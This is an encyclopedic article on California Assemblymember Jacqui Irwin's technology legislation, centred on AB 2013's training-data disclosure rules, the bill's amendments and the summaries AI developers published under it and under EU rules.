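# Jacqui Irwin and AB 2013, California's law on disclosing AI training data

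## Jacqui Irwin's career and earlier technology laws

Jacqui Irwin is a Democratic politician and former systems engineer who has served in the California State Assembly since December 2014. She won a seat in the US House of Representatives in November 2026. She wrote Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a 2024 California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data used to train their systems. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging it in federal court.

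Generative AI produces text, images, video, audio or similar content resembling its training data, which is the data it learned from. A chatbot's training data is mostly text, such as web pages, books and computer code. During training, the numbers inside the model are adjusted until its predictions fit the examples. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change or improve what it does, for instance on a smaller set of well-written answers to questions. Some training data is synthetic, meaning that a developer generates it to resemble real data, such as medical records for fictitious patients. AB 2013 also treats the data developers use to test, validate or fine-tune a model as training data.

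### From engineering to the Assembly

Irwin has a degree in systems engineering from the University of California, San Diego. She worked for three years at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and five at Teledyne, a technology manufacturer. She later entered local politics, joining the planning commission of Thousand Oaks, a city northwest of Los Angeles, in 2003. She ran for the city council the next year and became mayor in 2008. In 2014 she beat the Republican Rob McCoy for an Assembly seat with 52.3% of the vote, and she has won five more terms.

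Irwin has chaired the Assembly's Select Committee on Cybersecurity and served on its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard several of the bills described below. She had been writing rules for computer systems for almost a decade before AB 2013, though most of her work has been on other subjects, such as food date labels, gun violence restraining orders, and remedial courses at community colleges. Some of the arguments over those earlier technology rules, especially about how precise such laws should be, came up again with AB 2013.

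### Security assessments of state agencies

Her first such law was AB 670, in 2015. State policy already required California's agencies to have their information security assessed every two years, but nobody enforced it. Irwin said that fewer than a third of agencies had ever had an assessment, according to the bill's final floor analysis, the California State Assembly's *AB 670* (2015). A state audit that August helped her case. Of the 77 agencies that answered the auditor's survey, 73 did not fully comply with the state's security standards, and about a third did not expect to until 2018 or later, Government Technology reported. Many had also misreported their compliance.

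An assessment under AB 670 is a short outside inspection of an agency's computer systems. The assessors look for weaknesses, determine how far an intruder could exploit them and recommend repairs. The visit usually takes a day or two and costs the agency between $10,000 and $40,000, and a written report follows two to three weeks later. The state's information security office can conduct the assessment itself or require an agency to arrange one, and the law also allows the California Military Department to conduct it. The office decides which agencies to assess first by ranking them on a risk index, which can account for the health, financial and personal records they hold and any signs that they have been hiding failures.

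Earlier drafts of the bill, which CalMatters' *AB 670* (2015) preserves, required an assessment of every agency at least once every two years. The final version requires at least 35 assessments a year. The security office oversaw 384 state bodies, so a full round at the minimum rate would take about eleven years, compared with the roughly twenty that Irwin had complained it would take at the existing pace. Because agencies could wait much longer than two years, the risk ranking matters much more than it would have under the original plan.

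The bill's rules on sharing results became stronger as it was revised. The drafts would have given an agency's full results only to that agency, and the Department of Technology would have received only aggregated results. The final law sends the complete results and recommendations to the security office and the Office of Emergency Services. Only approved state employees and contractors may see an assessment's records while it is under way. Afterward, the ordinary public records rules apply, which let agencies withhold records that would reveal a system's vulnerabilities. The results therefore go mainly to officials, whereas AB 2013 requires companies to disclose information to the public.

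No legislator in either house voted against AB 670, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it in October 2015. Irwin said in a statement to Techwire (*Governor Signs Bill Requiring IT Security Assessments for State Agencies*) that the bill responded to the auditor's finding that "there is no enforcement" of existing controls. Paying for the assessments remained a problem. As the legislature took up the 2021–22 budget, Irwin told Techwire that another oversight hearing was a high priority, and her committee was looking at funding the Military Department's assessments in advance.

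### AB 1906 and the security of connected devices

In October 2016 attackers used Mirai, a network of hijacked routers, cameras and video recorders, to flood servers with traffic, taking down Twitter, Netflix and other sites for about six hours. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin's office cited the attack as a main reason for her bill AB 1906 in *Assemblymember Irwin Bill to prevent hacking of IoT devices signed into law* (2018). The law covers everyday objects with an internet connection, known as the "Internet of Things". It was the first state law to set security requirements for such devices, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *California Governor Signs into Law Bill Requiring Internet-Connected Devices to Have Reasonable* (2018).

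The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1906* (2018) requires companies that make connected devices for sale in California, such as home security cameras that owners can watch from a phone, to equip them with a "reasonable security feature or features". These features must suit what the device does and the information it collects, and must be designed to protect the device and its information from unauthorized access, use, alteration or disclosure. The statute has no list of approved features. A camera that films a bedroom presumably needs more protection than a light bulb, but the manufacturer must judge how much more, and a court may have to decide if the manufacturer judges badly.

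AB 1906 is specific only about passwords. If people can log in to the camera from outside the home network, its login counts as a reasonable security feature if each camera leaves the factory with its own password or makes the owner set up a new login before first use. A factory password of "admin" on every unit meets neither condition. The clause gives manufacturers a way to show compliance but does not ban shared passwords. It is also "subject to" the law's general tests, so a good password may not be enough if the rest of the camera is badly insecure.

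The law does not make a manufacturer responsible for unaffiliated software that the owner adds, and a shop that only puts its brand on a finished camera does not count as a manufacturer. Devices already subject to federal security requirements are exempt. Only the attorney general, city attorneys, county counsels and district attorneys can enforce the law, so the owner of a hacked camera cannot sue under it.

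AB 1906 was nearly identical to a state Senate bill, SB 327. Under a condition in both AB 1906 and the California Legislature's *CA SB327*, each bill would take effect only if the other also became law. People often call the result "SB 327". This time the votes were divided, with AB 1906 passing the Assembly 60–17 and the Senate 29–8. Brown signed both bills on 28 September 2018, and manufacturers had until 1 January 2020 to comply.

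Security specialists disagreed about the law. Robert Graham, the most hostile of them, argued in Errata Security's *California's bad IoT law* (2018) that devices become safer when manufacturers remove insecure features, while a duty to have security features encourages them to add more features. He also thought the password rule was based on a misunderstanding of Mirai. A typical camera has separate logins for the web page its owner uses, for Telnet (an old service for controlling a machine remotely), and perhaps for debugging. Graham wrote that most of the devices Mirai took over did make the owner choose a password on the web page, but the attackers got in through Telnet. By his account, many of the cameras in the attack that prompted the law could have met the wording of the password rule, the law's only concrete requirement.

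In *Thoughts on California's Proposed Connected Device Privacy Bill (SB-327)*, the Princeton researcher Noah Apthorpe was much more sympathetic to the bill's aim but found similar gaps. A company could number its cameras' passwords consecutively, making each one unique but easy to guess. TP-Link had created a similar problem in 2015, when it shipped routers whose WiFi passwords came from a hardware address that anyone nearby could observe. The alternative, requiring a new login at first use, fails if the owner never opens the settings page and an attacker does.

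A legislature could fix these drafting faults with a few more lines, but the dispute over the word "reasonable" is harder to resolve. Graham complained that no company can know in advance what it means, because attackers change their methods and every flaw looks obvious after the event. Irwin's office defended the vagueness as a choice, saying that specific technical requirements are "doomed to be quickly outdated". Both points seem partly right. A 2018 statute that listed particular features would look old by now, but "reasonable" gives little guidance to a manufacturer planning next year's camera. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2392* (2022) describes a partial solution that Irwin proposed in 2022. A device would satisfy the law if it complied with a labeling scheme that met criteria from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the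 federal standards agency.

In November 2018, Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the law "not a panacea" but a start in Schneier on Security's *New IoT Security Regulations*. He too expected companies to exploit the loose definition. He argued that companies compete on price and speed rather than security because buyers can't tell a secure camera from an insecure one and courts rarely hold software makers liable. A rule in one large state can change that for everyone, he reasoned, since maintaining a single secure version of a camera's software is easier than also maintaining a less secure one for the other 49 states. Graham had doubted that a California rule could do much about Mirai, since most of the devices it infected were outside the United States. Schneier's argument overcomes that objection only if manufacturers sell the same software everywhere.

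### Amendments to the California Consumer Privacy Act

In 2018 California also passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets residents find out what personal information a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Nearly everything in the act depends on what counts as personal information. The original definition was broad and covered information that "is capable of being associated with" a particular consumer or household, even with no name attached.

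At an Assembly hearing on the act, Irwin asked mostly about the businesses that would have to follow it. According to *Recap of the California Assembly Hearing on the California Consumer Privacy Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, she asked what share of businesses complied with Europe's comparable privacy law and whether the payments company Square did. She also asked about the threshold of 50,000 consumers or devices that brings a business under the act.

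In 2019 she proposed two changes to the definition. The more far-reaching, AB 873, would have dropped the "capable of being associated with" wording and excluded information that could be linked only to a household, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 873* (2019). The committee's staff warned that the bill might exclude items on the act's list of examples even when they identified someone. Privacy groups opposed the bill, and it failed in the Senate.

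AB 874 was narrower, and it became law after passing both houses unanimously. It added the word "reasonably" to the definition of personal information, so that information had to be "reasonably" capable of being associated with a consumer or household. The 2018 act had exempted information from public records only if a business used it for a purpose compatible with the government's reason for keeping it, and AB 874 removed that condition. It also corrected a drafting error by stating that personal information does not include data stripped of identities or combined into totals. These changes all favored business somewhat, but far less than AB 873 would have.

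Irwin drew criticism over the amendments for a possible conflict of interest, because her husband, Jon Irwin, was chief operating officer of Ring, which makes doorbell cameras. The concern is clearest with AB 873, which would have excluded some household data from the act, since doorbell cameras record a household's comings and goings. Irwin replied that she consults the Assembly's ethics officer about any potential conflict.

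### The 2026 campaign and AI

Irwin entered the race for California's 26th congressional district on 8 January 2026, when the Democratic incumbent, Julia Brownley, announced her retirement. AB 2013 had taken effect a week earlier. The district runs from Oxnard and the Santa Clara River Valley to Calabasas, according to the local radio report *Two candidates seek an open congressional seat* (Orozco, 2026). Irwin's opponent in November was Sam Gallucci, a Republican pastor.

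AI seems to have played little part in Jacqui Irwin's campaign. On its home page in May, the campaign promised to resist the Trump administration and to put public safety, affordability and the needs of Ventura County first, but did not mention AI. Apart from her statements for AB 2013, Irwin's comments on AI are hard to find, so her views on wider questions such as federal AI legislation are largely unknown.

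By 8 June, Citation Needed, which tracks spending by the technology industry, had recorded no spending by AI-focused political committees for or against Irwin. Such committees had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by the summer, WYSU (2026) reported. Citation Needed also recorded $366,028 from cryptocurrency committees in support of Irwin during the primary, more than half as much as the $708,000 her own campaign had raised. Crypto groups were backing Democrats in many districts that spring. The largest had put $15.8 million into nearly a dozen Democratic primaries by late May, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). The June figures do not show whether AI groups spent on Irwin's race in the autumn.

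Irwin won the House seat, and the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 26* (2026) showed her leading Gallucci by 61.7% to 38.3% on the evening after the election. Assembly terms end on the first Monday in December, so Deborah Klein Lopez succeeds her there on 7 December 2026. Irwin takes her seat in the House on 3 January 2027.

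## What AB 2013 requires and how the bill changed

AB 2013 added two sections to California's Civil Code. Section 3110 defines the terms, and Section 3111 requires developers to post the documentation on their own websites and lists the exemptions. Much of the law's reach depends on the definitions. The two sections fill less than three pages of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024).

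### Who must disclose, and when

AB 2013 defines a "developer" as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. The law has no size threshold, so a student who releases an image generator has the same duties as Google. A developer's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff do not count as members of the public, so the law does not cover tools built only for them.

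A "substantial modification" is a new version, release or other update that materially changes what a system does or how well it works, including the results of retraining or fine-tuning. The documentation must also cover validation data, which developers use to compare versions of a model as they build it, and test data, which they use to evaluate the finished model.

Suppose a small company fine-tunes a free language model on 50,000 recipes and launches it as a cooking assistant. If the fine-tuning materially changes the model's performance, the company seems to be a developer and must describe the recipes. It probably need not describe the original model's data, because the duty covers data "used by the developer". However, Assembly staff wrote in their last analysis of the bill, available in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), that only the original developer would have to disclose anything,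 even if someone else later fine-tuned the system. That reading is hard to reconcile with the bill's definition of a developer, which includes anyone who substantially modifies a system. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, a law firm briefing, warned that businesses that retrain other developers' models may have to comply.

Developers of systems already on the market had until 1 January 2026 to post their documentation. Since then, developers have had to post it before making each new system or substantial modification available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. The law applies to releases from 1 January 2022 onward, so it exempts a model from 2021 but covers a substantial update made to that model in 2023.

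Three kinds of system are exempt:

- systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, such as detecting break-ins or fraud, or keeping people physically safe
- systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace
- systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity

The words "sole" and "only" make these exemptions narrow. A general chatbot that a bank also uses to detect fraud would not qualify, nor would a military system that its developer also sells to city police.

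The law sets no penalty and assigns no one to enforce it, whereas Irwin's AB 1906 gave enforcement to the attorney general and local government lawyers. In *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the law to be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful business practices.

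### The twelve topics

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind the system. The law does not define how detailed that is, but the summary must cover at least these topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range, or an estimate for datasets that keep changing
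4. the types of data points, meaning the types of labels or, for unlabeled data, its general characteristics
5. whether the datasets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone
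9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them, and for what purpose
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection is continuing
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used, or continues to use, synthetic data (explaining why is optional)

Half of these topics begin with "whether", and a one-word answer could be enough for most of those. A developer that trained on much of the public web could answer yes to the copyright question without naming any book or photographer. The first four topics call for more description, so the usefulness of a summary depends heavily on how fully a developer answers them.

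For personal information, AB 2013 borrows the definition in the California Consumer Privacy Act, which Irwin had helped to narrow in 2019.

### Why Irwin proposed the bill

Irwin presented AB 2013 as consumer protection. She argued that people's confidence in AI had not kept pace with companies' adoption of it, and that confidence had to start with the choice of training data. Consumers could use the documentation to judge whether to trust a product, compare it with others or make up for its weaknesses.

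Irwin gave a medical example in KQED's *The Legislature’s Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*, a CalMatters profile. At a meeting of state legislators, she had heard a doctors' group discuss AI that helps dispense medication. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the systems were biased, because the companies did not have to disclose their training data. She compared this to a drug trial that enrolled only white suburban men. A doctor who knew this about the trial could be more careful with other patients.

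The Assembly committee's staff also cited LAION-5B, a large collection of images gathered from the internet that developers commonly used for training. The Stanford Internet Observatory had found 3,226 entries in the dataset that it suspected were child sexual abuse material. Findings like this are useful to the public only if people know which products were trained on the dataset, and they could learn that from a list of sources.

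Researchers had been asking for better dataset records for years before AB 2013. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. Topics include who paid for the dataset, whether the people in it consented, what errors it contains and which uses to avoid. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose any of these. It also lets them cover all the datasets used to train a product in one summary, whereas a datasheet describes a single dataset.

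The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024) quoted a newer proposal, the CLeAR framework from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which calls for documentation that is comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Irwin also wanted consumers to be able to compare products, but AB 2013 has no standard format that would make this easy.

The Senate committee also cited evidence that companies would not volunteer the information. OpenAI had refused to describe how it assembled the data for GPT-4, giving competition and safety as its reasons. Journalists had found that many companies did not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted work in it. Those companies would have to find out what their data contained in order to publish the information.

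### How the text changed

Irwin introduced the bill on 31 January 2024. The first version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), covered all AI, including systems that only make predictions or recommendations. It required developers to disclose five facts about each dataset: its source or owner, the categories of data in it, when the data was collected, when the developer first and last used it, and whether the developer had bought it, licensed it or found it in the public domain. They also had to disclose any use of synthetic data.

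Irwin's amendments of 22 April expanded the bill considerably. They added requirements to disclose the size and purpose of each dataset, any personal information in it, how the developer had cleaned it, and sample values. They also extended the definition of training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning. Almost every later change narrowed the bill or made it easier to comply with.

| Date in 2024 | Before | After |
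|---|---|---|
| 2 May | "A description of each dataset" | "A high-level summary of the datasets" |
| 17 June | "The number of data points" | The same, "which may be in general ranges" |
| 19 August | A definition of each category of data, with "the format of data points and sample values" | "A description of the types of data points" |
| 19 August | "A description of any cleaning, processing, or other modification" | "Whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification" |
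| 19 August | "An artificial intelligence system or service" | "A generative artificial intelligence system or service" |

The May change was a response to worries about trade secrets. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce had told the Assembly committee that a company's choice of training data is itself proprietary. The committee's staff partly agreed. They wrote that no single fact on the list was necessarily a secret, but that competitors might combine the facts to work out exactly what a developer had trained on. They proposed the high-level summary to prevent this.

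Supporters thought the industry was exaggerating the threat to trade secrets. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the bill, called the trade secret argument "a false narrative" at the Senate hearing in June, according to the group's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*. He said developers largely use the same data and differ in their training methods, which the bill left private. He also asked why companies announced every licensing deal if the data was such a secret. His point about the deals is fair but limited, because an announcement names one supplier without showing how much of its material the developer used or what other data it used. And if developers do use largely the same data, consumers would learn less from comparing their summaries.

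The final law has no exemption for trade secrets, which Perkins Coie called unusual. But Pillsbury pointed out in *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024) that the law does not override California's existing trade secret protections. xAI later raised the trade secret issue in its lawsuit.

The April wording would have required developers to define each category of information in a data point and give sample values. A data point is one item in a dataset, such as a photograph with its caption, and the caption is one category of information. The loss of the sample values in August matters because readers now have to rely on the developer's description of the data instead of seeing a little of it for themselves.

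Legislative staff recorded no specific reason for dropping the sample values or for limiting the bill to generative AI. The Senate's floor analysis, which CalMatters also preserves, described the August amendments only as restructuring definitions and relaxing the documentation requirements. The changes may have been meant to reduce opposition, since the list of opponents fell from eleven organizations in late June to three on 20 August, the day after the amendments. The Chamber of Commerce, the California Bankers Association and three insurance associations were among those that dropped off. Banks and insurers use predictive models to make loans and set prices, so limiting the bill to generative AI probably removed most of their reason to oppose it. TechNet, a technology lobbying group that had named Irwin its "Legislator of the Year" in 2017, remained opposed.

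The narrower scope also excluded some of the systems that had motivated the bill. The California Labor Federation had supported it partly because employers use AI in hiring and evaluating workers, but much of that software scores people without generating content. Irwin's own example was a system that predicts the right dose of a drug. A system that does only that is not generative AI, and since June the bill had also excluded tools built solely for a hospital's medical staff.

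### Other objections

The industry coalition had instead asked that the bill cover only "high-risk" AI, arguing that disclosures about low-risk systems would burden businesses with little benefit to the public. In June it added that the definition of AI could include simple regression, a basic statistical method that fits a formula to data. The Assembly committee's staff had responded to the coalition's first letter by suggesting a clearer definition of training, but they did not address risk. Legislators narrowed the bill by type of technology, so the law covers a program that writes birthday poems but not one that ranks job applicants by a numerical score.

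The coalition also called the definition of "developer" overbroad and vague. Staff replied that it was "broad, but not vague", because anyone who produced or substantially modified a system through training would have to describe the datasets they used. This makes sense for the recipe company, which knows what it added to the model. The reply also shows that in April the staff expected companies that fine-tune to disclose, which conflicts with their colleagues' later summary of the final bill.

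The coalition wanted to exempt every system in use before the law took effect, and it won a partial concession. Staff saw no reason to deny consumers information about products they were already using, but accepted that developers might have no record of when they had started and stopped using each dataset. The June version let developers of systems available before 2025 rely on whatever information was reasonably available. If they found nothing, they could describe how they had searched. The August amendments removed this allowance and instead exempted releases from before 2022. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the exemption covers few of today's popular chatbots. A company that had lost its records for a 2023 model was arguably worse off than under the June version. The final law requires developers to report when they first used the data, but not when they stopped.

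Fourth, the coalition asked for an explicit ban on private lawsuits. Staff replied that bills usually state what they permit or require, not what they don't. The enacted law neither creates a right to sue nor rules one out.

Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, objected to the phrase "but not be limited to", which comes before the list of topics and stayed in the bill through every amendment. With that wording, a developer that covers all twelve topics cannot be sure it has done enough.

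The Chamber of Commerce also questioned whether people would learn much about performance from the disclosures, arguing that a model trained on certain data may still not perform as needed in a particular use. This is true, since two developers can build systems of very different quality from similar data, and testing a system is the direct way to find out how well it does a job. But knowing what a system was trained on can help people predict where it might fail. The committee's staff described an experiment, reported in Scientific American, in which researchers trained a model on another model's output, trained a third on the second's, and so on. The tenth model answered a question about historical English architecture with gibberish about jackrabbits. This is an extreme case, but it shows why someone choosing a system might want to know about synthetic data. A doctor who learned that a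 dosing system had been trained only on data from white men would also know to test it on other patients first.

The Chamber's argument is stronger against the final law than against the April draft. A developer can now describe unlabeled data by its "general characteristics" and simply confirm that it used synthetic data. The doctor might not learn from either answer which patients were missing.

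Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, warned the Assembly committee that the hard part would be the format of the disclosures. If the aim was to inform reasonably tech-savvy members of the public, the group expected the law would have to prescribe a format, or the documents could be "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer". The legislature never prescribed one, but by August it had removed several of the more technical requirements, so the bigger risk for ordinary readers was that summaries would be too vague.

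### Passage and the other AI bills of 2024

The bill met less resistance as it became narrower. It passed the Assembly 56–8 on 20 May and the Senate Judiciary Committee 10–1 on 25 June. After the August amendments, the Senate passed it 38–0 on 26 August and the Assembly approved the Senate's changes 75–0 the next day, according to the official history in Plural Policy's *AB 2013* (2024). One Assembly analysis instead lists 39 senators in favor, including Senator Niello, who had cast the only vote against it in the Judiciary Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September.

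By Pillsbury's count, the legislature passed 38 AI bills that session, including AB 2013. Newsom signed 17 of them within about a month and vetoed the most controversial, SB 1047, which would have set safety standards for the largest AI models. One of the new laws, AB 1008, made clear that personal information inside an AI system still counts as personal information under the state's privacy act. Another, SB 942, requires generative AI providers to offer a tool for detecting content their systems made, but only if those systems average about a million monthly users, according to *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (Stauss, Davis and Sager, 2024), written while the bill was pending. Two bills that would have gone further than AB 2013 on training data failed. AB 2877 would have required consent before developers trained AI on children's personal information, and AB 3204 would have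 required organizations that train AI on personal information to register with the state and pay a fee.

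## What developers have published and what it reveals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each posted a training data summary by the 1 January 2026 deadline, according to Davis+Gilbert's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm briefing. Meta, xAI and some smaller companies have also published summaries. The summaries confirm what many people already assumed, such as that developers collect much of their data from the public internet, but they contain few facts about particular products. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names any dataset in its California summary.

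The summaries can also be hard to find, because AB 2013 requires developers to post them on their own websites but doesn't specify where on those sites. Two weeks after the deadline, Goodwin's lawyers noted a lack of documentation from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic, although according to Davis+Gilbert, Google's was already online.

### OpenAI's summary and the twelve topics

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is less than 300 words long and covers all the generative AI systems the company offers in California. The table compares it with the twelve topics in the law. A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of a word.

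| Topic | OpenAI's answer | How specific |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, third-party partners, users, human trainers and researchers | General |
| Purpose of the data | To help systems "better understand human language and the world" | General |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | General |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | General |
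| Copyright, trademark and patent | Some data "may be protected by copyright"; some is in the public domain | General |
| Bought or licensed | No direct answer, only that it partners with third parties to get some data | Not answered |
| Personal information | Some data may include it | General |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it | General |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy | General |
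| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing | Specific |
| First use | 2021 | Specific |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Specific |

Some of these ratings are debatable. "Trillions of tokens" may well satisfy the law, which allows general ranges, but it combines text, pictures and sound in one figure. The date of first use is specific but puzzling, because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and so was clearly training on large datasets before 2021. The date presumably refers only to systems the law covers.

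Because OpenAI published one summary for all its products, customers cannot make the comparisons Irwin had in mind, even between two of those products. For example, they cannot find out whether OpenAI trained its image generator on different material than it used for ChatGPT.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Google also wrote one brief statement, for services ranging from Ads and Search to YouTube and Gemini. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a paper that compares three of the summaries, quotes parts of it. Google is more definite than OpenAI about personal information, confirming that some of its datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information or both. It is less clear about copyright, writing that datasets may include protected material and that it uses them "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law", so readers can't tell how much of the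 material it licensed.

Meta's *Transparency about our training data* is a set of questions and answers about "AI at Meta" in general. Meta reports that it removes duplicates and low-quality content, removes identifying information from some data, and generates and uses synthetic data. QuillBot, a smaller developer that makes a writing assistant, uses a similar format in *AI Models and Training Data*, with questions such as how much data the company uses and how it acquired that data. It presents the page as a response to AB 2013 "and similar, applicable laws", so it seems to expect other states to ask for the same information.

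xAI published a California summary even though it is suing to block the law. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, judged it to be about as vague as OpenAI's. It is easy to confuse with xAI's safety framework, a separate document to which at least one article about AB 2013 links by mistake.

Anthropic's summary is the most detailed of the group, according to both Johnston and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. It follows the law's list item by item. Anthropic says it gathers public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, a program that visits sites and copies their contents. It describes the personal information in web data as incidental and says further training reduces how much of it appears in the model's answers.

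Johnston nevertheless found several gaps. Anthropic did not say when it first used any dataset. It referred readers to each model's documentation for the period of collection, but Johnston did not find the period in the document for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest model. Anthropic wrote only that its data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in what it collects, which would be true of any dataset.

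Anthropic has since published a different summary under European law, which bears on three of Johnston's other complaints. Johnston thought the "billions of tokens" that Anthropic reported in the California document was far too low. *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives a figure of more than 10 trillion tokens for text alone. Johnston also noticed that the California document did not mention the printed books Anthropic had bought and scanned, but the European summary lists "acquired physical texts" as a source. Anthropic marks audio as not applicable to Opus 5, so the summary does not support Johnston's suspicion that the company had left out audio, at least for that model.

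Johnston's main charge was that Anthropic had an AI write the document. The detection tool Pangram classified all of it as AI-generated, and the file's title still included the word "draft". Johnston put the probability that an AI wrote it at about 99.99%, based on Pangram's claimed error rate of one in 10,000 human texts. But that rate is how often the tool wrongly flags human writing, not the chance that a flagged text is human. The charge is still plausible, but for someone trying to learn about Claude's training data, the missing dates matter more than whether an AI wrote the document.

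### The European Union's summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Developers must fill in a standard form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The form has separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Developers give the size of their data as a range, and the top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

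AB 2013 left unclear what a company must report when it significantly modifies someone else's model, as the maker of the cooking assistant did. Under the form, the company reports only on the data it used for the modification, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Developers that keep training a model after its release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

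Developers give better answers about size and dates when they fill in a fixed form. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. xAI's crawler collected data from January 2024 to June 2026. The company also confirms that it licensed some text and images from rights holders, while OpenAI does not clearly tell Californians whether it did so.

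Developers can still be vague wherever the form has a free-text box. The form asks for a summary of the most relevant domain names they crawled, which website owners could learn a great deal from. xAI answered with types of site, such as "patent and technical databases". Anthropic gave some types of site and the domain endings .com, .org and .net. The form also asks for the period of collection. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, gives a cut-off date of January 2025 but no starting date.

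Nobody appears to have scored the California summaries systematically, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) have scored the European ones. They devised 242 checks in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Checks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a transparency score, while those for accessibility and ease of comprehension count toward usefulness. An exhaustive search had found only five European summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

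Many more have appeared since. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the project's website, has links to 80 summaries, 64 of them with grades. The researchers could not find summaries for another 46 models that they believe need one. These are some of the grades:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
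| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

The best grades went mostly to small companies and public projects, so a developer doesn't need a large legal department to write a good summary. These developers may also have less to hide, since many set out to use openly available data. xAI's summary scored higher for usefulness than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, although xAI is the one fighting California's law in court. Outside researchers cannot inspect the training data, so although they can notice an empty box or a contradiction, they might still give a good grade to a false answer that sounds reasonable.

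### Enforcement

The Unfair Competition Law, the likely route for enforcing AB 2013, lets the attorney general and some local prosecutors sue a business for practices that break other laws. A court can order the business to comply and impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear whether a court would count a missing web page as one violation or many.

Private lawsuits are possible but harder. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026*, another law firm briefing, told businesses to prepare for them. But a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the violation, and most people who read a vague summary have not. A subscriber, however, might argue that they would not have paid for a chatbot if they had known what was in its training data.

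Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that California's Department of Justice has asked for money from the fund attached to the Unfair Competition Law to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. The state had not enforced AB 2013 when Sokhansanj wrote about it for the Institute for Law & AI in January 2026. Popular AI still described enforcement as only a possibility on 30 November, so the state seems not to have enforced it since.

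If the state did act, a missing answer would be easier to challenge than a vague one. The law plainly requires developers to give the date they first used their datasets, so a prosecutor would only have to show that the date is missing. A prosecutor who objected to "publicly available data" as a description of sources would have to persuade a judge that a high-level summary requires more detail, with no official guidance to rely on.

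European regulators can impose much larger penalties. The law firm Slaughter and May puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and is already investigating whether developers' summaries comply, according to a Euractiv report that the AI Accountability Lab cites.

### What the law does for copyright owners

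AB 2013 does not require developers to list the copyrighted works they used, and it does not determine whether training on those works is lawful. In the United States, that depends largely on fair use, the part of federal copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

There is little sign so far that the disclosures make it easier to determine whether AI systems violate other people's rights, although Davis+Gilbert expected them to. Copyright applies automatically to most new writing and pictures, so anyone who knows that a developer copied large parts of the web already knows that it copied protected work. OpenAI's statement that its data "may be protected by copyright" is less definite than that.

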